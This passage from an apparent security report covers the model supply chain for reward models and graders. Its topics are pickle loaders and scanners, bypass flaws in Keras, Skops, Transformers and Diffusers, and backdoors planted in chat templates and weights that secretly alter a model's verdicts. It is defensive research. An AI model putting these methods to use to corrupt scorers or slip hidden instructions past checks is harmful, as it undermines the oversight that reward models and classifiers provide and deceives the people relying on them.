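Python code can change the type of an object while it runs, so no analysis of the source will find every legitimate import. When PickleBall meets an unlisted import, it therefore puts an empty placeholder in the model and raises an error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. Many unlisted imports belong to leftover training records, which the model can work without.

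The team tested PickleBall on 252 models they took to be harmless and 84 malicious ones. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%) and none of the malicious ones. A model counted as loaded only if its output on a test input matched its output under ordinary pickle.

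PyTorch's weights-only mode also stopped all 84 malicious models, but it loaded only 157 of the harmless ones (62.3%). It loaded every harmless model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall loaded some models from each of those four, but it failed on two speech models that weights-only mode could load.

Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 occurred because saved models from YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, two libraries for recognising objects in images, refer to the same code by inconsistent names. Fixing this would raise the overall success rate considerably. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to make the lists for a library, which it does only once, and typically added less than 2% to the loading time.

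The perfect score against malicious models should be read with some caution, because the attackers who made the 82 models from Hugging Face had no reason to plan for PickleBall, which did not exist yet. A determined attacker could try to cause harm by combining calls that the list permits. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on their system, but they did not rule one out.

Ohayon and colleagues object that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so it would treat an attacker's functions as legitimate if the attacker had already altered that code. This is true, but a user with a compromised library would probably be at risk before loading any model. Their complaint about upkeep is more practical. Someone has to make new lists when the library changes, and five of the 16 libraries needed manual edits to their source code before PickleBall could analyse them.

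PickleBall also does not protect against behaviour hidden in a model's weights, which Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude from the threats it covers. A reward model with planted errors would therefore load normally.

### Six flaws in settings presented as secure

Keras is a library for building neural networks, and Skops is a Hugging Face project for saving scikit-learn models. Both are designed to restore a whole model safely from one file, using a JSON description instead of pickle. Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, that blocks Python code embedded in a model's layers. Skops shows the user any unfamiliar types in the file and does not load the file until the user approves them.

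Digregorio and colleagues examined the source code of Keras's safe mode and Skops and found three previously unknown flaws in each. All six allowed a crafted file to run arbitrary code. Before their work, the public register of software flaws had no entry for Keras's safe mode and only one for Skops, probably because few people had looked.

Keras rebuilds a model by looking up the functions and classes named in its JSON description. The first flaw was that Keras did too little to check that these were its own, so an attacker could list an unrelated Python function as a layer. Version 3.9 restricted the search to trusted modules. The team then found that functions inside those modules could be misused, and that one of them could turn off safe mode. The Keras developers then added stricter checks and a list of forbidden internal functions.

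Exploiting the third Keras flaw required no technical skill. Keras accepted the safe mode setting for files in an older format but ignored it without warning. Google's security team, which handled the report, first declined to fix the flaw and wrote that it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. The Keras developers disagreed and extended the protection to the older format in version 3.11.3.

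Two of the Skops flaws arose because Skops checked one part of the description but used another to decide what to run, so a user could approve a harmless-looking type and run something else. Version 0.12.0 made the two agree. The last flaw was in a tool that writes documentation for models, which switched without warning to a pickle-based loader if a file was not in the expected format. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to permit this explicitly.

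JSON cannot run anything, but in both libraries the loader turned it into function calls, much as the pickle machine does with its own instructions. The file's security therefore depended on how well the loader checked each step. Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." This fits any format that can rebuild arbitrary objects, but not safetensors, whose loader makes no such calls.

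Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people about these settings without telling them the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Respondents saw short examples of code that loads models and rated how comfortable they would be running them, from 1 to 10.

| | Keras, safe mode off | Keras, safe mode on | PyTorch, weights-only off | PyTorch, weights-only on |
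|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average comfort | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| People worried about arbitrary code | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Safe mode reassured participants more than weights-only mode did, perhaps partly because of its name, although weights-only mode permits much less. Participants also knew that weights-only mode would require them to get the network's code separately, which some may reasonably have seen as another risk. Four of the eight people who still worried about code with safe mode on were security specialists. More than 90% of the non-specialists did not list it as a concern.

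The team recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. Safe mode still had a large effect, and the team concluded from a statistical test that it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly half the participants were not worried about arbitrary code even with PyTorch's restrictions off, although the format then allows such code by design.

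### Why scanners miss dangerous files

A scanner inspects a model file before anyone loads it. Scanners usually read the instructions in a pickle file without executing them and check the functions they name against a list of dangerous ones. A restricted loader instead allows only what is on an approved list.

A list of forbidden functions is hard to complete because Python and its libraries contain so many functions, and each new library adds more. Many that look harmless can call others or open further files. If an attacker finds a dangerous function that the list omits, the scanner passes the file, whereas an omission from a list of permitted functions usually only stops a harmless model from loading. The scanner also has to interpret the file exactly as the loader will, and an attacker can look for differences to exploit.

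Kellas and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 336 models. ModelScan, from the company Protect AI, reads files without running them. ModelTracer, a research tool, loads the model and monitors the resulting requests to the operating system.

| Tool | Approach | Malicious models stopped | Harmless models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 75 of 84 | 236 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 44 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
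| Weights-only mode | Restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 157 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 201 of 252 |

Five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its list. Three more loaded further malicious content only while running, so a static scan could not find it. ModelScan stopped reading the last one before the end of the malicious part. ModelTracer monitored only a few kinds of system activity, which did not include file reads or writes, so it missed models that stole or altered data on the disk.

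The same function can be harmless in one model and dangerous in another, so scanners also produce false alarms. According to Ohayon and colleagues, about 98% of the unsafe flags on Hugging Face are false. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That rate is far higher than the one malicious model in about 7,700 that Zhao and colleagues found with MalHug, which also suggests many false alarms. Users who see so many warnings may learn to ignore them.

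Hugging Face combines several scanners and shows the most severe result. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working examples of their six flaws several weeks after the details had become public. Hugging Face labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and gave one no final label because a scanner never finished. The two Keras examples labelled "Unsafe" were each flagged by only one scanner, a different one each time.

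Both files marked "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Protect AI's scanner reported "No issue" for them even though it could not check them. Hugging Face had promoted Skops as a secure way to share models. Two harmless Keras models were labelled "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code. In the survey, 39 of the 53 participants said that a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable loading a model.

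### SafePickle and machine learning

Ohayon and colleagues designed their scanner, SafePickle, to work without a list of forbidden functions. It calculates what percentage of a file's instructions each pickle instruction accounts for, so files of different sizes can be compared. The team trained ordinary machine-learning classifiers to separate malicious files from harmless ones using only these percentages. The idea is that a file built to attack a computer has a different mix of instructions from one that only rebuilds a model.

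Researchers collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, converted their instructions into readable Python, and labelled them by hand. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test set and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones.

Those rates match a test on a fifth of the collection (16 malicious and 130 harmless files) that caught 14 of the malicious files and raised four false alarms. With so few malicious files, catching or missing one more would change the detection rate by about six percentage points.

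Ohayon and colleagues summarise their results with the F1 score, which penalises both missed files and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of malicious files caught, FP the number of harmless files flagged and FN the number of malicious files missed. They report 90.01 out of 100 for SafePickle, compared with 62.75 for the best existing scanner. But with 14 files caught, four false alarms and two misses, the formula gives about 82. The published figure matches the average of this score and the equivalent score for harmless files, which is higher. SafePickle still comes out ahead on this dataset, by a smaller margin.

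SafePickle did less well on models from outside its own collection. When its random forest was trained on that collection and tested on PickleBall's, it caught 93.0% of malicious files but cleared only 60.8% of harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 81.22 for SafePickle, above PickleBall's 76.09. However, applying the F1 formula to SafePickle's rates and the 82 malicious and 255 harmless files they list gives about 59. The same calculation for PickleBall reproduces its reported score. Picklescan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, scored 86.79 on the same data, higher than either figure for SafePickle.

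Scanner results can also vary greatly with how a team interprets them. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan accepted 236 of 252 harmless models, but Ohayon and colleagues found that it accepted none in nearly the same collection. Ohayon and colleagues counted a model as detected if ModelScan reported any issue with it, which may explain much of the gap.

SafePickle's clearest advantage was on files designed to evade scanners. It detected all nine samples that its team rebuilt from earlier research, most of them hidden inside compressed or nested archives. Existing scanners nearly always failed on these samples. In a separate set of five malicious files, SafePickle caught all five, while Picklescan and ModelScan each caught four. A check takes less than a millisecond, so a hub could run SafePickle on every upload alongside its other scanners.

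An attacker who knew how SafePickle worked could try to evade it by giving a malicious file an ordinary mix of instructions. Ohayon and colleagues leave testing this to future work. They have published their dataset but not their code, so other researchers would have to rebuild the scanner to test it themselves.

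## Custom loading code and configuration files

Some models, including some with safetensors weights, come with Python files that normally run only with the user's permission. But in 2026, security researchers reported several flaws that let a repository run its code without that permission.

### Why some models bring their own Python

Running a model requires a program that arranges its weights into layers and does the arithmetic. Hugging Face calls the model's skeleton its architecture, and a set of weights for that architecture a checkpoint. The Transformers library contains the code for many architectures, so the repository for a model that uses one of them only has to supply the weights and a configuration file.

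An author who designs a new architecture has to supply any code that the Transformers library lacks. A reward model that adds a single output to a supported language model can use the library's existing text classifier. One that scores each step of a solution, or builds on a language model the library doesn't include, may need custom code. InternLM's reward models and Qwen's process reward model both come with Python files.

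Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains how to publish a model with custom code. The publisher writes one Python file for the configuration and another for the network, then uploads both with the weights. The JSON configuration file gains a list of the custom class to use for each task, and the library uses this list to determine which code to fetch.

### What happens when a user allows the code

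Loading starts with one function call that names the repository. Transformers first downloads the configuration file. If the file points to custom classes, the library checks whether the user has permitted custom code through the trust_remote_code setting, and stops loading if not. Otherwise, it downloads the Python files that the configuration names, along with any neighbouring files they depend on, to a local cache. It then imports them, builds the network from the classes they define and loads the weights.

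Python runs a file's main body as soon as a program imports it, so hostile code can run before the model produces its first score. ThreatRoundup notes that in the ARTEX agent's campaign, anyone who gave permission ran the hostile code before the library had read any weights.

The imported code runs inside the user's program with the user's permissions, so it can change other parts of that program, including the function that passes rewards to the policy.

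The setting that allows custom code is all or nothing. Enabling it lets a model's files copy passwords as well as define layers, and the user can't allow the arithmetic while blocking network access. PyTorch's weights-only mode and PickleBall at least use lists of permitted functions. The permission also tends to apply to more than the user first approved. If a team writes it into a training script, it covers every later version of the model and any other model that a colleague loads with the same script.

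A refusal offers less protection than the setting's name implies, because it only makes the library stop where its developers have placed a check. It doesn't isolate the model from the rest of the machine.

### Two flaws in Transformers

The first flaw, CVE-2026-4372, needed no permission from the user. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces it to three weaknesses that became dangerous together. Transformers copied every setting in a model's configuration file into its internal state, including private settings that model authors were never meant to control. One of these private settings could point to a separate repository of kernels, small routines that speed up a model on a graphics processor. Transformers then downloaded that repository and ran its Python without checking trust_remote_code.

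Configuration files were left open to additional settings partly by design. Hugging Face tells model authors that a custom configuration must accept any additional setting and pass it on, because the library has more settings than one author will define.

The attack worked only if the user had installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the 27 weeks around the exposure period, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. Downloads don't correspond exactly to machines, since one download can serve many servers and one server can download a package many times. Still, kernels had less than 1% as many downloads, so the Transformers figure greatly overstates how many installations were at risk. Pluto Security argues that the kernels requirement concentrated the danger on GPU servers with valuable credentials,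 which is plausible. Reward models usually run on such servers. The company demonstrated the flaw with its own test repository and reports no real attack that used the flaw.

OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable and doesn't mention the kernels package. But Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, says a change to the library introduced it in version 4.56.0, on 29 August 2025. Pluto Security identified the exact change, so its narrower range is probably right. Both sources advise upgrading to 5.3.0 or later.

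Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026 through huntr, a vulnerability-reporting site. Huntr's automated system closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024, so Pluto Security had to contact Hugging Face by another route. Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March, but the vulnerability's public record didn't appear until 24 May, 81 days later. Until then, tools that compare installed software with public records couldn't flag the flaw. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among routine repairs, without stating its severity. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

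The fix makes Transformers ignore two dangerous internal settings in configuration files and require permission before loading kernels from outside Hugging Face's own kernel collection. Pluto Security criticises the first change because, like a scanner's list of forbidden functions, it blocks only known dangers. A list of approved settings would be safer, but it would conflict with the rule that configurations accept any setting. The permission check addresses much of the criticism, because it would still apply if someone found a new route to the kernel loader.

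The other Transformers flaw overrode the user's refusal more directly. It affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), published on 3 June, the library read a new value for the permission setting from the model's configuration file and used it when loading a component inside the model. An attacker could therefore grant permission that the user had refused. Few people would use LightGlue to score text, but the general loading function chooses an architecture from the configuration file, so an attacker who writes that file could select LightGlue.

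OSV lists only version 5.2.0 as affected, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists every version before 5.5.0. GitLab's range probably includes some early versions that are not affected, because Transformers is older than LightGlue. But if GitLab is right about the later versions, someone who upgraded to 5.3.0 to escape the kernels flaw was still exposed to this one, so 5.5.0 is the safer minimum.

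### Three flaws in Diffusers

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, uses the same permission setting. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes how an attacker could bypass it. The library first downloaded the repository and looked for custom code, then read the files again from the disk and imported any custom code it found. An attacker could make the second step find code that the first had missed.

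In CVE-2026-44827, the step that checked for custom code and the step that loaded it used different rules to recognise it, so a Python file with one particular name passed the check but still ran. The attacker didn't have to change the configuration file, and the model could keep working normally.

CVE-2026-45804 arose because Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, getting the newest version each time. If an attacker changed the repository between the requests, the library checked the old version and loaded the new one. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the requests. The attack failed if the user already had the files. An attacker couldn't reliably target a particular person, but repeated brief changes to a popular repository would eventually succeed against someone.

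The third, CVE-2026-44513, covers three variants that another researcher reported. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) says one variant affects users who take a model from one repository and its loading code from another, because Diffusers searched the wrong repository for custom code. The other two affect users who load a model from a local folder, because Diffusers then skipped the download step, which included the check.

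Zafran, the security company where Zaban and Shani work, reported the first two flaws on 19 March. Version 0.38.0 fixed all three. Zaban and Shani date its release to 30 April, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May. The sources disagree more widely on when the timing flaw became public. Zaban and Shani say 20 May, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) lists a publication date of 15 July.

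Hugging Face moved the check into the function that fetches custom code from the hub or a local folder. This is a better design than adding a separate check for each variant, but it didn't prevent every bypass. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another security release, version 0.42.1, on 27 October. It fixed a way to bypass the same setting through the component names in a model's configuration. A user still on 0.38.0 would not have that fix.

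| Flaw | Condition, besides loading a hostile model | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | The optional kernels package | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x according to Pluto Security; all before 5.3.0 according to OSV | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | The model uses the LightGlue loading route | Transformers 5.2.0 according to OSV; all before 5.5.0 according to GitLab | 5.5.0 |
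| CVE-2026-44827 | None | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | A new download at the moment of a change | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Code from a second repository, or a model in a local folder | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |

In all five cases, files under the attacker's control helped determine whether the user's choice applied. The LightGlue configuration replaced the choice. The kernels configuration sent the library down a code path that had no check, and the Diffusers repositories caused the check to examine something different from what the library later ran. A loader avoids this fault if it records the user's choice once, never lets a downloaded file change it, and consults it immediately before running any downloaded code.

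### Code saved before the user answers

A milder flaw in Transformers led to a public dispute about its severity. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reported on 1 September that the library could save a repository's custom text-generation code on the user's disk before prompting the user for permission. If the user refused, the code stayed on the disk but didn't run. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that the library might run the saved file later while loading a model the user trusted.

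Hugging Face rejected that warning. In a statement that CERT/CC added on 24 September, the company explained that two repositories cannot share a saved file, because the folder for each file includes the full identifier of the repository version it came from. It rated the flaw 4.3 out of 10, compared with 7.8 in the public record. The lower rating seems fairer, because the higher one assumes that the attacker can run code, which the permission check still prevented, according to CERT/CC's own description.

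This record also changed. CERT/CC first listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and said no fix was available. The later notice lists 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, with a fix in 5.17.0, released on 9 September. A user who read only the first notice might have upgraded to 5.9 and wrongly assumed the problem was fixed.

### Graders and environments made only of code

Some oversight components are programs with no weights. A rule-based grader, a reward function or an evaluation metric can be a short program. A training environment is usually a larger one that sets a task, lets the policy act and calculates the reward. Refusing to run downloaded code isn't a workable defence for someone who wants to use one of these, because the code is the whole component.

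Public hubs distribute metrics and training environments in several forms. Hugging Face's Evaluate library can download a metric as a Python script and run it inside the user's program. Prime Intellect's Environments Hub distributes training environments as Python packages. OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face introduced in October 2025, packages environments as containers, and the training program exchanges actions and results with them over a network.

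Once a program imports an ordinary Python package, the package's code has the same access as the rest of the program. Some packages also run code during installation. A container can prevent the package from accessing the host's files and passwords, unless the user shares them with it, but it can't prevent a malicious grader from giving full marks to wrong answers.

Graders for programming tasks need extra care because they also run code written by the policy. A developer may run the policy's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code, but leave the grader outside it with full access to the training server. The sandbox then protects the server from the policy's code, but not from any malicious code the grader's author included.

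A reviewer can realistically read a grader of a few hundred lines, but an environment that installs dozens of other packages is much harder to review because any of them could alter the result.

### How far the remedies go

The most thorough way to secure a custom architecture is to move its code into the library. The library's maintainers can then review the code, the model's publisher can no longer change it by editing a repository, and users can load the model with `trust_remote_code` off. Moving the code takes work, though, and maintainers may not want to support an unusual reward model that only a few teams use.

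An author can also publish the code as a separate package, an option Hugging Face describes. Users then install and import the package themselves instead of letting Transformers download files from the model's repository. This makes the decision to run the code more visible and lets a team manage versions with its usual tools. However, the author still controls the code, so the package is no more trustworthy than the repository.

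A team that needs a model immediately can read its code and keep a local copy. The four Python files of InternLM2-7B-Reward total about 3,000 lines, which an experienced programmer could read in a day or two. The reviewer also has to check the configuration file. In the kernels flaw, the hostile code was in another repository, and Pluto Security warns that even a careful reader might have mistaken the setting that pointed to it for a harmless performance option.

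Copying a repository without reading it can be worse than downloading it each time. The local-folder variants in Diffusers ran custom code without any check. For users who couldn't upgrade, OSV recommended searching the folder and its component subfolders for unexpected Python files before loading anything. A team that has reviewed its copy can also delete every Python file that the model doesn't need.

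Pinning means requesting one exact version of a repository by its commit hash, a long code that the version-control system computes for each saved state. A branch name such as "main" does not pin a version, because the version it refers to changes whenever the publisher uploads something new. Pinning also prevents the timing attack on Diffusers, since both requests return the same version. According to Releasebot, Diffusers itself has fixed the repository version at the start of each load since release 0.41.0.

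Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers that affects people who have already given permission to run custom code. In some cases the library looked up the newest version again just before fetching the code, so a publisher could replace harmless code with hostile code after the first lookup. The library printed a warning with advice to pin a version, but ran the new code anyway. Hugging Face's security team acknowledged the flaw.

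Pinning a model's version is most useful after a review, but it may still leave some of the code free to change. A configuration file can refer to classes in a different repository, and pinning the model doesn't necessarily pin that code. Reviewers need to find every such reference and pin or copy the code it points to. They also need to reconsider the pinned version periodically, because it doesn't receive the publisher's fixes.

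Hugging Face chose a more drastic remedy for datasets. Its Datasets library used to let a repository include a Python script that downloaded and prepared the data, and Zhao and colleagues found nine malicious scripts of this kind. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, dropped support for these scripts, so publishers must provide data in standard formats that the library can read with its own code. Users no longer have to decide whether to run each dataset's script. However, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began with a malicious dataset, showed that the programs reading the data can still have exploitable flaws.

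Model hubs can't copy this policy as easily. Most datasets fit into tables or collections of files, but a new model architecture needs code that the library doesn't yet include. A hub could refuse custom code for reward models with standard designs, which don't need it, and allow it for others. A team that runs custom code can limit the damage it could do by isolating the scorer from credentials and the training program.

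## Changes that alter a model's verdicts without running hostile code

Safe formats, malware scans and isolation protect the computer that loads a model, but they do almost nothing to show whether the model's verdicts are right. A reward model with altered weights might give a score of 3 to an answer that deserves −2. It can do this without any program opening a file or contacting a server, so a scanner would find no hostile behaviour.

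Researchers have publicly demonstrated such changes to a model's weights, its chat template and the code that defines its architecture. The template is the easiest to change because editing it requires no training.

### Hidden instructions in chat templates

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who comes between a model's developer and its users. The attacker downloads a legitimate GGUF file, changes only the chat template and publishes the result on a hub, without access to the model's training or the users' servers. This position is easy to occupy because large developers usually release full-precision weights, and other people make most of the smaller GGUF copies that users run.

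The altered template behaves like the original until a user's message contains a phrase the attacker has chosen. It then adds a hidden instruction to the text the model reads, ahead of any instructions from the person running the model. Without the phrase, both templates produce identical text, so a tester cannot tell them apart with ordinary questions, however many they try.

The team tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original and the altered template, both with and without the phrase. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the original template and no phrase to 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. In the other two conditions it changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points on average, presumably mostly because of the extra words in the question.

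The wrong answers were fluent and often close to the truth. For example, one model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States.

The size of the effect varied widely, with Llama 3.1 70B answering 0.2% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answering 67.6%. Larger models did worse within the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, which fits the team's suggestion that models that follow instructions more faithfully also follow hidden ones more faithfully. But the study does not establish the cause, and the two Mistral models scored 2.6% and 29.2% despite being almost the same size.

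In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include a particular web link in the answer. The models did so in about 90% of cases when the link was visible, 81% when it was concealed in the answer's formatting and 67% when it was encoded. The abstract's figure of more than 80% therefore holds for two of the three variants.

Fogel and colleagues ran all 18 models on llama.cpp, a program for running GGUF files, and repeated the tests with three of the models on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The results differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. Similar results are to be expected, because all four programs use the template to assemble the text before the network processes it.

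### Wrong labels from unchanged weights

The questions in that study had factual answers, whereas a safety classifier assigns labels. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to safety classification by having chat models classify short texts in five tasks, one of which was separating spam from legitimate messages. It also changed only the template, but its hidden instruction was present in every input, and the model itself had to detect the trigger.

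The table gives their results for 400 spam-test messages with a single-word trigger. Half of the messages belonged to each class, so a model that ignored the instruction should give the attacker's chosen label about 50% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy with the original template | Accuracy with the altered template, no trigger | Messages with the trigger given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
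| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.5% | 94.75% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.25% | 92.75% | 98.75% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 82.5% | 90.25% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 77.25% | 51.75% | 99.75% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 60% | 69% | 96.25% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 57% | 56.5% | 64.75% |

The two Llama models would be the most worrying to a user, since their ordinary accuracy barely changed. Mistral Small's accuracy on clean messages fell almost to chance, which even a short test would expose. Placing the instruction in every input has this weakness, which the method of Fogel and colleagues avoids. The attack was also less reliable with more labels. With six product categories, Llama 3.1 70B chose the attacker's label for 35.6% of the triggered texts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

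### What scanners and surveys found

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The one scan result they kept, for a version of Phi-4, showed no warnings. Hugging Face had checked the file for known malware, unsafe pickle content and other dangerous structures, and the file had none. Wang and colleagues also found that Hugging Face's checks missed their templates. When they asked a language model to inspect the templates, it caught only a small fraction.

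In 2024 a researcher reported that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF files, allowed a template to execute arbitrary Python on the user's computer. The developers fixed this by confining templates to a sandbox. The sandbox doesn't stop a template from inserting a hidden instruction, because adding text to a conversation is a template's normal function.

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers. Hugging Face decided that it was not a vulnerability in its platform, and LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

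There was little sign of real abuse at first. In early 2026, Hodgkinson examined the templates in about 156,000 GGUF files for *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the software company Splunk. The survey compared the template that a repository displays with the one inside the file. Differences generally had innocent causes, such as adapting a model to different software, and Hodgkinson called the threat "plausible but currently unexploited".

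*Canary* (2026), an audit of 185,000 GGUF models by an unnamed author, reports 24 malicious templates, of which 20 tried to run code and four only altered the model's output. *Canary* claims "zero false positives" but cautions that a finding does not prove a model malicious. The clearest example among the four comes from a repository whose name marks it as a test, so fewer than four may be real attacks. Düzgün's November scan, which found the Mir2k campaign, is stronger evidence that someone has used the method against real users.

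Templates are few enough for people to review. Fogel and colleagues report that in April 2026 the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates. One person reading 20 each working day would finish in about eight months, and a hub could then concentrate on new ones. Reviewers might still miss an alteration, since the one in the study added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds.

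### From chat models to scorers

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small change to a model's architecture code can redirect its output for inputs the attacker chooses while leaving its ordinary behaviour intact.

None of these experiments used a reward model. The template studies tested chat models, and Briglia and colleagues tested models that process images and text. How well the results apply to a scorer depends on what kind of scorer it is.

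The template results should apply almost directly to an AI judge, which is itself a chat model. However, a user might notice the tampering by reading the judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. In a separate test of Qwen3-8B as an agent, Fogel and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning openly acknowledged the hidden instruction whenever the attack succeeded.

A reward model that outputs a single number leaves no such trace. It is trained to score text rather than reply, so it cannot obey an instruction in the usual sense. But the text its template assembles still affects the score, which is why InternLM could steer its reward model with system prompts.

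*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measured how much the input format can change a reward model's verdicts, even without an attacker. It scored the same ethical test items in two formats, one of which added an instruction suited to the task. On one set, five reward models with unchanged weights picked the right item 41.7% to 58.5% of the time in the format without the instruction, which is close to guessing, and 69.3% to 78.7% of the time in the format with it.

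A chat template alone can have a similar effect. *TOPReward* (2026) bases robots' rewards on the probability, according to a vision-language model, that a video shows a completed task. On one set of videos, adding a chat template to Qwen3-VL-8B lowered the measure of how closely these rewards followed task progress from 0.947 to 0.269, where 1 is perfect.

These results show that formatting can badly degrade a scorer's verdicts, but not that an attacker could use a template to make a reward model favour a chosen kind of answer. When a reward model compares two answers, a sentence added before both may raise or lower both scores by about the same amount and leave the winner unchanged. The effect of a template edit is therefore harder to predict for a reward model than for a chat model.

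Reward models and classifiers have the same kinds of inner layers as chat models, so a change to those layers can affect a score just as it can affect a chat model's text. The size of the effect would need testing.

### Why nobody can read the weights

Changing weights takes more work than editing a template, but not much more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their review of security threats, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, that anyone can weaken or remove a downloaded model's refusals with fairly light fine-tuning (further training on a limited set of examples). People openly share the resulting models. Such a change can affect one kind of behaviour while leaving most of the model's abilities in place. Researchers have used related methods to plant hidden faults in judges and classifiers.

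A reviewer would learn very little from reading the 7.36 billion weights of InternLM2-7B-Reward. A weight such as 0.0173 has no meaning by itself, because the model computes each score from sums over billions of weights, and the same weight contributes to verdicts on cooking, law and mathematics. Fine-tuning can spread a new preference across a very large number of weights by changing each one slightly, so there is no single altered line to find, as there is in a tampered template.

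Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes backdoors in weights as nearly invisible to code review and static analysis. Both methods examine instructions, and a weight file contains none. An alternative is to test the model's behaviour, but theorists have shown that, under common cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can escape any efficient test.

A user who has a trusted original can avoid the difficulty by comparing digests, although a mismatch reveals only that something has changed.

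### Converted copies

Comparison becomes much harder when the user has a converted copy. The most common conversion is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, InternLM2-7B-Reward would shrink from 14.7 GB to about 4 GB.

In a simple version, the converter divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a step size s for each block. It replaces each weight w with a whole number q, and the program that runs the model multiplies q by s to get an approximate weight:

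q = round(w / s), approximate weight = s × q.

With a step of 0.01, quantization stores a weight of 0.0173 as the integer 2, which the program later reads as 0.02. Four bits can represent only 16 integers, so nearly every weight in the quantized copy differs from the original. The two files therefore have different digests even if the person who converted the model was honest.

The user could instead check the size of each difference. Simple rounding moves a weight within the block's range by at most half a step, so a larger change would look suspicious. But some converters deliberately round certain weights to a value other than the nearest, because this keeps the output of a whole layer closer to the original, so an untampered copy can fail the check. A copy that passes may still behave differently, since billions of small changes can add up.

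Repeating the conversion is a better way to check the copy if the user can get the original and knows exactly how the copy was made, because the same program with the same settings should produce the same file. In practice, the user may not know the program's version or which sample texts it used to decide where precision mattered most. A team whose computers have enough memory can avoid this problem by using the developer's own weights or converting them itself.

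Templates are easier to compare, because quantization does not alter them. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and shows every line that differs from the developer's version. They warn that the tool would raise many false alarms, because organisations often edit templates to add their own instructions or safety rules.

Comparing a reward model's template with that of the language model it was built on can also flag legitimate changes by the real publisher. For example, Skywork, a developer whose reward models have ranked near the top of RewardBench, removed the start-of-text token from the templates of its first two models so that software would not add it twice.

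### Faults that nobody planted

In the card for its second 27-billion-weight model, Skywork warns users who prepare the text in two steps to remove a duplicate start token. A user who kept the code written for the first version could therefore give the second a faulty input. Skywork also warns that the default method of computing attention, an operation inside each layer, may contain bugs that "significantly degrade performance" for this model. Such bugs could make the scores wrong even if every downloaded file is genuine.

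A classifier's labels can also be wrong even when its weights are good, because the names of its numbered outputs come from a separate list in its configuration. In the Hugging Face discussion *Possible bug in model?*, dk-crazydiv reported that a public emotion classifier had three of its four names mixed up. The discussion includes the example "I am furious", which the model labelled as joy. A developer who filtered data by these labels would keep and discard the wrong texts.

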